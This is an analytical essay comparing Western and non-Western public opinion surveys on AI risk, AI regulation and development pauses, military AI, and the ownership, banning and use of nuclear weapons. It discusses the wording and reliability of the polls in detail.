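Pessimism about AI has grown quickly in the West. In Public First's 2024 poll, 39% of Americans thought that AI would make society better and 34% thought it would make society worse. Optimists still led by 40% to 36% in 2025, but trailed by nine points in 2026. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, optimists went from leading by four points in 2025 to trailing by 13 a year later, and Dahlkamp reports a similar change among young people in the UK.

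In Pew's 2021 survey, about twice as many Americans were mainly concerned about AI as were mainly excited. By 2026, more than five times as many were, though Roser notes that the 2021 question used a slightly different description of AI. Among Americans under 35, the share who were mainly concerned rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

Pew Research Center reports that concern about AI has risen since 2025 in five countries, all of them Western: Sweden (by nine points), Poland (eight), the Netherlands (seven), Hungary (six) and Australia (four). Pew does not have earlier figures for every country, so it could have missed increases elsewhere. According to Stanford HAI, the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but anxiety also increased.

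Ipsos found that attitudes shifted suddenly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, and have changed little since. But this is an average across 32 countries, and it could stay steady even if worry grew in some of them and confidence grew in others.

### Losing jobs and losing control

People who tell Pew they are concerned about AI may be thinking of unemployment, fake videos or human extinction. These worries call for different policies. Retraining programmes might help people who lose their jobs, but would not help keep a powerful AI system under human control.

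When Gallup asked its 48 test participants what AI meant to them, they mostly talked about chatbots. General questions about AI may therefore measure opinions of ChatGPT better than opinions of the more powerful systems that safety policy is meant to govern. Pew's questions on jobs and inequality are more specific, but they concern economic harm.

Of the four polls from 2026, Public First's has the most information on loss of control. GZERO Media reports that losing human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears across the 15 countries, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents said scenarios in which AI "takes control" were a major source of anxiety. GZERO Media does not break this fear down by country. It ranks countries by their answers to the question about society, and Nigerians could expect AI to improve society while fearing loss of control as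 much as Canadians do.

According to Dahlkamp, the top concerns in the US in the same poll were misinformation, deepfakes and job losses. So even in the country where people worry most about AI, loss of control was not the leading worry.

Pollsters have asked more direct questions, but mostly of Western publics, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. YouGov gave people in several Western countries a list of possible causes of human extinction and asked them to choose the three most likely. Between 9% and 16% included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war.

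These results are compatible because Quinnipiac's respondents could express concern about AI without giving up concern about anything else, while YouGov's had only three choices. Someone who fears nuclear war, a pandemic, climate change and AI, in that order, would count as concerned in the first poll but would not mention AI in the second. If pollsters asked the first question in the US and the second in India, the results would show a large gap even if the two publics agreed completely.

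Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a collection of poll questions up to 2025, shows how little polling data there is. It contains 12 questions on superintelligence and loss of control, which three organisations asked in ten countries. On average, 62% of people agreed with the concern. Another 13 questions on extinction or catastrophe, also from ten countries, averaged 49% agreement. Questions about how likely extinction is, rather than how worrying, came from only two countries and averaged 28% agreement.

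Some people outside the West also fear AI. Lau and Nugroho describe a Gallup interviewee in South Africa who proudly called ChatGPT his company's fifteenth employee, but also feared that AI would learn people's weaknesses. "This thing is gonna kill us", he told the interviewer. One interview cannot show how common his view is, but he would have had to combine both feelings into a single answer to Pew's question.

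## Do they want different AI safety policies?

Most people in both Western and non-Western countries want governments to regulate AI. The two groups may disagree about pausing AI development, since Western publics lean towards a pause and respondents in the few Chinese samples lean against one. Very few polls have asked about a pause elsewhere in Asia, or in Africa or Latin America. Publics also differ over whom they trust to make the rules, but these differences don't follow a simple split between Western and non-Western countries.

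### Regulation

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 70% believed AI needs regulation, including a majority in almost every country. Only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. In emerging economies, half of respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so many people there probably welcome AI and also want it regulated.

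Chinese students are the clearest example of people who are optimistic about AI and also want it regulated. In April 2024, China Brief's *Survey* (2024) polled 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. It found that 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society and 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate it, so at least 65% agreed with both statements (80 + 85 − 100). The article's summary misprints the figure for regulation as 31%, but the results section gives 85.3%.

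A tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content may have raised both figures, but it is unlikely to explain them entirely, since most of the same students disagreed with two other statements.

Americans responded much like the Chinese students when asked a similarly broad question. China Brief cites a November 2022 poll in which 82% of US adults supported government regulation of AI. Fewer supported a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth University found 55% in favour in January 2023, and the research group Rethink Priorities later found 70% using similar wording. The Chinese students were not asked about a specific agency, so the 82% is the fairer comparison with their 85%.

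Recent US polls also find strong support for controls. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that, in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted it kept under human control.

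In YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence*, between 55% and 73% of respondents in each of seven EU countries said effective regulation mattered more than encouraging development. The Melbourne figure of 70% is for a less strict question, whether AI needs rules. Someone in India or Nigeria might say yes to that and still put development first, and the figure doesn't show how many people would.

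### A pause in development

Opinion is more divided on a pause. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (the UK, Germany, Spain, Canada, the US and France) for the news organisation Politico on 13–15 September 2026. Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian-language news site, reports that between 45.1% and 50.8% of respondents in each country thought AI was already advanced enough and that further development should pause. Between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted work on more powerful models to continue because they expected it to greatly benefit humanity. The poll did not include any non-Western countries.

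Public First's 15-country poll earlier in the year did include non-Western countries, but GZERO Media (2026) mentions no question about a pause in it.

American support for a pause was higher in a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online, inviting them by text message or through a survey panel (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Public Citizen, a US campaign group, reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. 5% wanted development to go "as quickly as possible".

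The following table compares these results with older American polls and two Chinese ones. China Brief reports all the 2023 figures and both Chinese results.

| Who answered | When | What they considered | For a pause | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, YouGov | 2023 | A pause on certain kinds of AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| US adults, Rethink Priorities | 2023 | The same question, with a different description of the open letter | 51% | 25% |
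| US adults, Bryson Gillette | 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% | Not reported |
| Adults in six Western countries, Public First | 2026 | A pause, or continued work on more powerful models | 45–51% | 31–40% |
| Students at two elite Chinese universities | 2024 | A worldwide pause of at least six months on large-scale AI | 35% | 43% |
| Chinese respondents, Center for Long-Term AI | By 2024 | A pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27% | Not reported |

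The differences among the American results probably come mostly from wording. YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter, while Rethink Priorities told them that "some" had, and found less support. The 2025 question made the pause conditional on safety, which few people would oppose. The 2026 question gave arguments for both sides. Concern about AI rose in the US between 2025 and 2026, so it seems unlikely that support for a pause really fell.

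Both Chinese results are lower than every Western one. The Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, also found that 5.65% supported a six-month pause on all research into large AI models. If respondents could choose only one of these options, about 33% in total wanted some kind of pause, close to the 35% among students. Like the students, most of these respondents wanted AI governed but did not want its development stopped, and 91% supported mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for large AI models used in social services.

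It is less certain how far ordinary Chinese people share this view. Students at Tsinghua and Peking are among the best educated people in the country, and many may hope to work in technology. The American polls covered adults of all ages and took place about a year earlier, soon after the open letter had made the idea of a pause familiar. Elite American students asked the same question in April 2024 might have answered more like the Chinese students than like American adults.

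Fear of the authorities may also have affected the answers. The student survey was anonymous, but participants gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment. China Brief notes that the students' support for regulation and for cooperation with the US matches the Chinese government's preferences. A pause, by contrast, would conflict with the state's support for leading AI companies. A cautious student might therefore give all three answers, though the answers may also be sincere.

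*Existential threats*, published by The Elders, a group of former political leaders, gives a far higher figure for Chinese support for a pause than either poll. But it does not identify the survey behind that figure, so the figure cannot outweigh two polls whose questions are known.

### Extinction as a reason to act

Many people in Western countries take the possibility of human extinction from AI seriously but do not treat it as an urgent political issue. Irtafax reports that in the six-country poll for Politico, between 55% and 65% thought it was almost inevitable or saw a substantial or moderate risk of it. On average, 12% thought it was almost inevitable. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or non-existent.

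*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) shows that few US voters consider AI a top issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The 25% who thought extinction likely but did not name AI made up over 90% of all those who thought it likely (25 ÷ 27).

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from June 2025 surveys in the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland, where people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. They also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Extinction was the theme least likely to mobilise them, while jobs and children were the most likely. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths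 and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The test measured how people respond to campaigns, so it does not show that they would oppose a law to prevent extinction.

Voters may also rank AI higher as a concern when they have more choices or look further ahead. GZERO Media reports that just over a third of respondents in Public First's 15-country poll placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The article gives no separate figure for the non-Western countries.

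Chinese students seem less convinced than US adults that AI could destroy humanity. China Brief reports that 17% of the students agreed it could pose an extinction-level threat, while 64% disagreed. The researchers based their question on a 2023 YouGov poll of US adults, in which 17% thought extinction from AI was very likely and another 27% thought it somewhat likely. The comparison is loose because the Americans rated likelihood and the Chinese students rated agreement.

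The two countries look more alike on a nearly identical question about the likely causes of extinction. Chinese students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last among similar options when Rethink Priorities surveyed them in 2023. But when the Chinese students ranked only the risks of AI, existential risk received the second-most first choices, behind surveillance and loss of privacy.

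### International rules and trusted regulators

The US and China develop many of the most powerful AI systems, so international rules would have little effect without them. Of the Chinese students, 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between the two countries, and 26% agreed. We can't infer from this which agreement they would accept, or whether they would allow foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

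Americans have supported some agreements with China while also wanting to stay ahead of it. China Brief cites two polls from late 2023 by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an American organisation. In one, 59% of voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare and 20% did not. In the other, 71% of US adults disapproved of the chip designer Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. In September 2026, according to Irtafax, Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 favoured a pause by 44% to 40%, but nearly half said the US should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

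Some evidence suggests that people in other non-Western countries support international oversight. In The Elders' 2024 poll of the US, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia, 65% of respondents wanted more international governance of AI. The poll's summary does not show how much the five countries differed.

In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the US, China and their own country to regulate AI. In 2026, it repeated the questions in 12 other countries and territories, none of them Western.

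| Median share who trust each to regulate AI effectively | 25 countries, 2025 | 12 countries and territories, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 53% | 34% |
| US | 37% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 43% |

The 2025 figures come from Stanford HAI's AI Index, as reported by the Ukrainian technology news site dev.ua. The 2026 figures come from Pew Research Center (2026).

The two surveys covered different places, so the table does not show that trust in China rose or that trust in the EU fell. Nine of the 25 countries surveyed in 2025 were EU members. People there were partly judging their own regulator, which may have raised the EU's median.

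Still, the 2026 results suggest that many people outside the West would not want a Western regulator to set the rules. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the US or the EU. Singaporeans trusted China and the EU most, while people in Ghana, Peru and Colombia trusted the US and China about equally. People in Chile and Thailand trusted all three about equally. The US was the most trusted only in the Philippines.

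These answers may reflect people's views of the countries more than their views of AI rules. Among Peruvians, 57% of those with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. Trust also varied with how much people had heard about AI. In Sri Lanka, 76% of those who had heard a lot trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 44% of those who had heard less. In most places with this pattern, people who had heard less were also more likely to say they were unsure.

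Trust in national governments on AI varies widely among non-Western countries. About eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trust their own country to regulate AI, but roughly four in ten or fewer do in Chile, Colombia, Peru, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Stanford HAI reports that Southeast Asians trust their own governments most on AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

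Futurism reports that 44% of Americans in Pew's 2025 survey trusted their own country to regulate AI and 47% did not, while median trust across the 25 countries surveyed was 55%. Americans and Pakistanis may both want strict rules, but Pakistanis are much more likely to trust their government to enforce them. Low trust could lead Americans to prefer independent inspectors or international bodies, or to expect little from any regulator. Pew's questions cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

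### Human control over weapons

Military AI allows a closer comparison, because Jungherr and colleagues put the same six uses to people in all nine of their countries.

| | AI supports decisions | AI makes suggestions and people decide | AI acts on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
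| Lethal | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes | Suggests ways to attack during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

Respondents rated how appropriate each use was on a scale from 1 to 7. In every country, they rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. The least accepted use, the system that kills without human intervention, averaged below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the UK, at 3.89. Jungherr and colleagues mistakenly give the midpoint as 3.5 elsewhere in their paper.

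Respondents in China and Taiwan were more accepting of military AI overall than Europeans were, and they distinguished less sharply between lethal and non-lethal uses. This could reflect a cultural difference between Western and non-Western publics, or it could reflect the threat of war between China and Taiwan. The survey cannot show which matters more because it included no other non-Western publics.

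Support varied much less between countries than between individuals, with only about 5% of the total variation lying between countries. This variation between countries fell by almost half when Jungherr and colleagues accounted for individuals' attitudes, such as how beneficial they considered AI and how willing they were to use military force. Much of the gap between countries therefore reflects how common these attitudes are in each population.

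People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. The researchers suggest that some people may want their own army to have AI because they consider it dangerous, especially if they expect rival armies to use it. Worry about AI can thus lead people to support more military AI as well as stricter limits.

People can accept a use of AI and still want it banned. A Taiwanese respondent might accept an autonomous defence system as long as China could build one, but prefer a treaty that prevented both sides from having such systems.

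## What people in 24 countries say about owning and banning nuclear weapons

Western and non-Western publics both support banning nuclear weapons, but they differ greatly on owning them. In June 2023, at least two-thirds of respondents in each of 24 countries supported the treaty that bans nuclear weapons (the TPNW). The same researchers asked people in 23 countries whether they would approve if their own government built nuclear weapons or added to its arsenal. Most respondents would approve in eight of those countries, all of them non-Western.

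Both results come from *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, for which the online sampling firm Cint and its subsidiary Lucid recruited 27,250 people, from 810 in Taiwan to 2,011 in the US. Scholars had previously published only a few studies of nuclear opinion outside Western democracies, including ones on Brazil, India and China. The survey took place while Russia was making nuclear threats over Ukraine. The researchers consider this an advantage because people pay more attention to questions about a subject in the news, but the answers may not describe opinion in calmer years. In China, the researchers left out some questions, including the one on building weapons, because of political sensitivities and sampling limits.

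After the article appeared in January 2026, Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog found errors in their code and published a corrigendum. They withdrew the claim that a majority in every country held mixed views, supporting both deterrence and disarmament. The results on the treaty held up when rechecked, and the results on building weapons and on whether using them can be moral were left unchanged.

### How the researchers scored mixed views

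Sukin and colleagues gave each respondent two scores from 0 to 3, one for deterrence and one for disarmament. Suppose a Turkish woman gives these answers.

| Index | Question | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Should the US use nuclear weapons if an ally suffers a nuclear attack? | Approves | 1 |
| Deterrence | Should it do so if the attack is conventional? | Disapproves | 0 |
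| Deterrence | Should Turkey build nuclear weapons? | Approves | 1 |
| Disarmament | Can the use of nuclear weapons be morally justified? | Strongly disagrees | 1 |
| Disarmament | Should the US reduce its arsenal? | Approves | 1 |
| Disarmament | Does she support the TPNW? | Neither supports nor opposes | 0 |

She scores 2 on each index. The researchers then compared the two scores and put each respondent into one of four categories:

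- none, if either score is 0;
- mild, if both are 1;
- moderate, if both are 2, or one is 2 and the other 1;
- high, if one is 3 and the other at least 1.

Her views are moderately mixed. If she only somewhat disagreed that nuclear use can be moral, she would lose a point but stay in the same category. If she also opposed cuts to the US arsenal, her disarmament score would be 0 and her views would count as not mixed at all, although she would still lean against nuclear use.

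The question about the US arsenal is a weak measure of support for disarmament among people outside the US, because they are judging another country's weapons, while Americans are judging the weapons that protect them. An Egyptian who wants nuclear weapons for Egypt and fewer for the US gets a point on each index, but the two views don't conflict if that person wants Egypt to be stronger and the US weaker.

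The researchers score how mixed each person's views are, from 1 (not mixed) to 4 (highly mixed). The average respondent scores 2.2, a little above mild, according to the corrigendum by Sukin and colleagues. Most people held at least mildly mixed views in 16 of the 23 countries with full data. The exceptions were Australia, the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Japan, Slovakia and the US.

Six of those seven exceptions are Western. In the corrected figures, the average share of respondents with mixed views was 49% across the 11 Western countries and 66% across the 12 non-Western ones. The share was 84% in Egypt and 39% in Slovakia. The groups overlap, since mixed views were more common in Poland (64%) than in Brazil (62%) and less common in Japan (43%) than in the United States (49%). Even so, the argument that publics do not fall into blocs fits the corrected figures less well than it fit the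 original ones.

### Banning nuclear weapons

Support for the treaty is the best evidence that Western and non-Western publics agree. In the corrected figures, it ranges from 68% in the US and Saudi Arabia to 85% in Mexico, and averages 75% across the 11 Western countries and 77% across the 13 non-Western ones, including China. The researchers also found a two-point gap between countries with a US nuclear guarantee and non-nuclear countries without one.

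Governments' positions do not reliably predict these answers. Germany, Italy and Slovakia rely on the American nuclear guarantee and have not joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, yet public support for it is higher there than in South Africa, which has ratified it. Opposition exceeded 10% only in Nigeria (13%) and South Africa (12%), both of which had ratified the treaty before the survey. Indonesia, where 74% of respondents supported the treaty, has ratified it since.

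The wording made the treaty easy to support. The researchers described it as a United Nations treaty that "seeks to ban all nuclear weapons worldwide" and gave no argument against it. Many respondents had probably never heard of it and were reacting to the idea of a world without nuclear weapons. They did not have to say whether their own country should disarm first, or what should happen if another country cheated.

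An older poll addressed some of these points and still found wide support. Ploughshares' *Worldwide public opinion favors eliminating nuclear weapons* describes a 2008 survey of 19,142 people in 21 countries. The pollsters asked about a proposal that set a timetable for nuclear-armed countries to eliminate their weapons, required all other countries not to develop them, and included monitoring of every country, including the respondent's own. Between 62% and 93% were in favour in every country except Pakistan, where 46% were in favour and 41% against. Because the results were similar 15 years apart, support for a ban is unlikely to depend on one choice of words or on the war in Ukraine.

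### Building them

Sukin and colleagues measured support for proliferation with a question that begins "Imagine that your government decided to build (more) nuclear weapons." Respondents chose one of four answers, from strongly approve to strongly disapprove. The table below combines the results with those on the treaty and on morality, in order of approval for building.

| | Approve of building (more) weapons | Of which strongly | Support the TPNW | Strongly disagree that nuclear use can be moral |
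|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 85% | 48% | 80% | 37% |
| Saudi Arabia | 79% | 45% | 68% | 31% |
| India | 75% | 35% | 76% | 25% |
| South Korea | 69% | 26% | 77% | 50% |
| Turkey | 66% | 39% | 77% | 53% |
| Indonesia | 62% | 19% | 74% | 26% |
| Taiwan | 60% | 18% | 80% | 35% |
| Nigeria | 56% | 27% | 75% | 27% |
| Poland | 48% | 11% | 74% | 44–50% |
| Brazil | 47% | 19% | 81% | 44–50% |
| Mexico | 41% | 12% | 85% | 61% |
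| France | 39% | 9% | 69% | 36% |
| South Africa | 38% | 15% | 71% | 41% |
| Belgium | 37% | 9% | 74% | 44–50% |
| UK | 36% | 6% | 71% | 44% |
| US | 34% | 8% | 68% | 38% |
| Six other Western countries and Japan | 13–31% | 3–7% | 75–82% | 44–70% |

The second column of figures is the share of all respondents who strongly approve. The six other Western countries are Australia, the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Slovakia and Sweden.

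Western and non-Western publics appear divided in the first column but not in the treaty column. In the first column, no Western public gives majority approval, while approval is at least 38% in every non-Western public except Japan. Differences in sampling cannot explain why the columns differ, because the same people answered both questions during the same week or so.

The gap is wider when strength of opinion is taken into account. Total approval in Poland and Brazil differs by one percentage point, but 19% of Brazilians strongly approve, compared with 11% of Poles. Brazilians are also more likely to strongly disapprove (33% to 18%), so opinion is more polarised in Brazil. In Egypt, nearly half of respondents strongly approve, which is more than the total approval in France.

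The question itself explains part of the contrast, because people in countries that already have nuclear weapons were judging an increase. An American who values the existing arsenal but sees no need for a larger one would disapprove, while an Egyptian who wants even one bomb would have to approve. The fairest comparison therefore leaves out France, India, the UK and the US. Among the remaining countries, approval is still higher outside the West. Poland is the only Western country where approval is higher than in South Africa, and Japan is the only non-Western country where it is lower.

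Respondents also had to imagine that their government had already decided. Some may approve because they trust the government or do not want to criticise it in a survey. That could raise approval particularly in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, where criticising the government is risky. Support there might be lower if respondents were asked whether their country needs nuclear weapons.

Being Western is also difficult to separate from being under American protection, because every Western country in the survey either has a US nuclear guarantee, by the researchers' coding, or is the US itself. Only Japan, South Korea and Turkey are non-Western and protected. Most South Koreans and Turks would approve of building nuclear weapons, while most Japanese would not. The guarantee evidently does not satisfy everyone who has it, but three countries are too few to show how much it affects opinion.

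Scholars have long thought that Egypt, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey might seek nuclear weapons. They have not considered Indonesia or Nigeria a substantial risk, though majorities there would also approve.

### A second survey with a middle answer

GlobeScan's *Global Attitudes toward Nuclear Weapons*, a short summary by an opinion research firm, covers 27 countries without nuclear weapons. Of the respondents, 36% supported their country developing them, 37% opposed it and 27% were neutral. GlobeScan gives no sample sizes, so these figures deserve less weight than those from the 24-country survey.

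The order of countries is very similar in the two surveys. GlobeScan found the strongest support in Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Indonesia, which all have clear majorities in the table above, and strong opposition in Japan, Italy and Germany, all in the bottom row. The surveys asked different questions, so this match suggests that the differences between countries don't come mostly from the wording.

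The surveys also show that opinion does not divide between Western and non-Western countries. GlobeScan reports that majorities in Latin America, as in Europe, did not want their countries to pursue nuclear weapons, with Colombia and Argentina among the most opposed. In the 24-country survey, support for owning them also falls short of a majority in Brazil and Mexico. Support is high in parts of Africa, the Middle East and Asia, so a comparison of "Western" and "non-Western" averages overstates support in Latin America.

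Sukin and colleagues made people choose a side on building weapons but allowed a neutral answer on the treaty. Offering a neutral answer changes the totals. Suppose 45% of a public supports building, 28% opposes it and 27% has no real view. Support is 45% with a neutral option, but 58.5% if the undecided have to choose and split evenly. Some of the smaller majorities, such as Nigeria's 56%, may depend on the lack of a neutral option.

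GlobeScan also found that in many non-nuclear countries, large shares of respondents thought their country already had nuclear weapons or did not know whether it did. These respondents may have taken a question about building nuclear weapons to be about maintaining an existing defence.

### Do people just say yes?

In Egypt, 80% support the ban on nuclear weapons and 85% would approve of building them, so at least 65% must hold both views (80 + 85 − 100). The minimum is 51% in India but only 2% in the US, where 68% support the ban and 34% approve of building more. Perhaps respondents in Egypt and India agree with whatever a survey puts to them.

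The question on morality helps test whether respondents had a habit of agreeing, because agreement is the pro-nuclear answer. Across all countries, 45% strongly disagreed and 20% somewhat disagreed that "the use of nuclear weapons can be morally justified", so most people were willing to say no. Disagreement fell short of a majority only in India and Nigeria. Many people in those two countries gave a positive answer to all three questions, and a habit of agreeing is most plausible there.

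It is much less plausible in Egypt. More than half of Egyptians disagreed that nuclear use can be moral, and 85% approved of building the weapons, so over a third must have done both. Those views are consistent for anyone who wants the bomb to deter attackers and hopes never to use it.

The scoring of mixed views allows a stricter test. A person who said yes to everything would get 3 points for deterrence but only 2 for disarmament, because they would lose a point for agreeing that nuclear use can be moral. Those scores would put them in the "high" category, so the share of people who said yes to everything can be no larger than the share in that category. In Sukin and colleagues' corrected figures, the category includes about 30% of respondents in Egypt, India and Turkey, and between 8% and 15% in Western countries.

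In the worst case, everyone in the high category said yes automatically. Excluding them would lower approval for building weapons from 85% to 78% in Egypt, since (84.7 − 29.9) ÷ (100 − 29.9) = 0.78, from 75% to 64% in India, and from 69% to 62% in South Korea. Turkey and Taiwan would keep majorities of about 52%, and only Nigeria would lose its majority, falling to 45%. Automatic agreement may therefore exaggerate the gap between Western and non-Western publics, but it cannot have produced most of it. The calculation does not account for people who only lean towards yes when they are unsure.

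Sukin and colleagues were more concerned that people might give conflicting answers because they know little about the subject. They looked at respondents who ought to know more, who should score lower for mixed views if ignorance were the cause. In the corrected figures, these groups score slightly higher. The average is 2.2 for everyone, 2.3 for people with graduate degrees and for people who say they follow politics, 2.4 for military veterans, and 2.5 for people who work in law, national security, government or international organisations.

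This check is less useful against automatic agreement, because it relies on what respondents said about themselves. Someone who tends to say yes may also claim to be a veteran or to follow politics closely, which would raise those groups' scores.

### South Korea and the price of the bomb

South Korea has the most polling on whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons, and the results can vary widely between polls. The Asan Institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026), an annual poll by a think tank in Seoul, put support at 80% in April 2026. Four months later, Gallup Korea found 65% in favour and 30% against, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). Sampling error on about 1,000 people is too small to explain the 15-point gap. Support may have fallen between the two polls, or the two organisations may have asked in different ways.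 Poland and the US are also about 15 points apart in the 24-country survey, but a gap of that size would be weak evidence of a difference between two countries if their figures came from different polls.

Asan's own series, which should be more consistent, has risen steadily in recent years. The Asan Institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2025* (2025) reports 70.9% for 2024 and 76.2% for 2025, then the highest since Asan began asking in 2010.

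Most South Koreans seem to want their own nuclear weapons in addition to American protection. Support for a South Korean bomb is usually explained by declining trust in the US, but in the Asan Institute's 2026 poll it rose along with confidence in the American nuclear guarantee, which gained ten points to reach 59%. In the same poll, 97% supported the alliance with the US and 60% wanted American nuclear weapons to return to the country. Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea’s nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning* supports the usual explanation with a poll in which 47% of South Koreans disagreed that the guarantee was sufficient against North Korea, while 41% trusted it.

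South Koreans' support for having nuclear weapons falls sharply when they consider the possible consequences. The Korea Institute for National Unification, a state-funded research body, found about 60% support in 2023, down from 71.3% in October 2021. It then asked whether South Korea should still have the weapons if this led to various crises. Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament* reports that support dropped to 36–37% if other countries imposed sanctions. The institute concluded that surveys on whether South Koreans want nuclear weapons needed fundamental rethinking.

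Sukin and colleagues did not mention sanctions or other downsides to respondents in any country. If sanctions reduced approval elsewhere by the same proportion as in South Korea, only Egypt would keep a majority, at about 52%. This is only an illustration, because Saudis or Indians may worry about sanctions more or less than South Koreans do, and India has already built its weapons. But it suggests that the eight majorities are open to having nuclear weapons rather than demanding them.

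South Koreans also disagree along party lines. Gallup Korea found that 78% of voters for the conservative People Power Party support having nuclear weapons, compared with 60% of those for the governing Democratic Party, a wider gap than the one between Turkey and Nigeria. Experts and officials differ from the public. *Breaking Bad*, a paper published by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, surveyed South Korea's "strategic elites" and concludes that concerns about a nuclear South Korea are exaggerated. However, 51% of the elites who oppose nuclear weapons would support them if they lost faith in American protection, for instance because a future president withdrew US troops.

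## Would publics outside the West accept the use of nuclear weapons?

Publics outside the West would probably accept the use of nuclear weapons about as readily as Americans would, at least against an enemy without them, but researchers have tested this in very few countries. Results for India, Israel and China resemble those for the United States. South Koreans and Russians were reluctant to support nuclear use when asked about wars against nuclear-armed enemies, as were Americans when asked about a war with Russia.

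Large majorities in Egypt and South Korea support building nuclear weapons, but many supporters may want them only as a deterrent, so their support does not show whether they would accept using the weapons in a war.

Public approval could affect what governments do. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British members of parliament and American and British government employees. Participants were more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a country that had none when they learned that the public supported it.

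### The American experiments

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who coined the term "nuclear taboo" in the 1990s, meant that people do not even consider using nuclear weapons, which is stronger than ordinary disapproval. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains that this can be tested, because people who regard an act as taboo should not easily change their minds about it when its benefits grow or its drawbacks shrink.

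Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tried this with Americans. In their scenario, al-Qaeda had an atomic bomb laboratory in Syria, which the US could attack with nuclear or conventional weapons. They randomly assigned people to groups that were given different odds of success. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), a blog post about an early version of the paper, reports that a small majority preferred the nuclear strike when it had a 90% chance of working and the conventional strike had 70%. Support for the nuclear strike rose further when the gap widened.

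Press and colleagues concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Those who still opposed a nuclear strike seemed mainly to fear a precedent that could lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the US or its allies.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) tested support for a nuclear strike with much graver moral consequences, in a scenario meant to recreate President Truman's choice in 1945 between bombing Japanese cities and invading Japan. According to Stanford News (2017), a representative sample of Americans read a mock news story in July 2015 in which Iran attacked a US warship and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, which would lead to 20,000 American deaths, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender.

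Some people read that the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others read that it would kill 2 million. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said in a talk that 60% of the first group approved of the strike, as did almost 60% of the second. The difference was not statistically significant.

One objection is that a president would have more than two options. *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz, 2024) repeated the Iran story with Americans in 2021 and added a question about withdrawal. About 54% would approve if the US carried out the strike, but only 40% preferred the strike to continuing the ground war, and about a third preferred it to bringing the troops home before Iran surrendered. Support among the same people therefore ranged from a third to more than half, depending on the question. Schwartz argues that the 54% may matter most, because leaders probably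 care more about how the public reacts after a strike than about what it would have preferred.

### Is there a taboo among the public?

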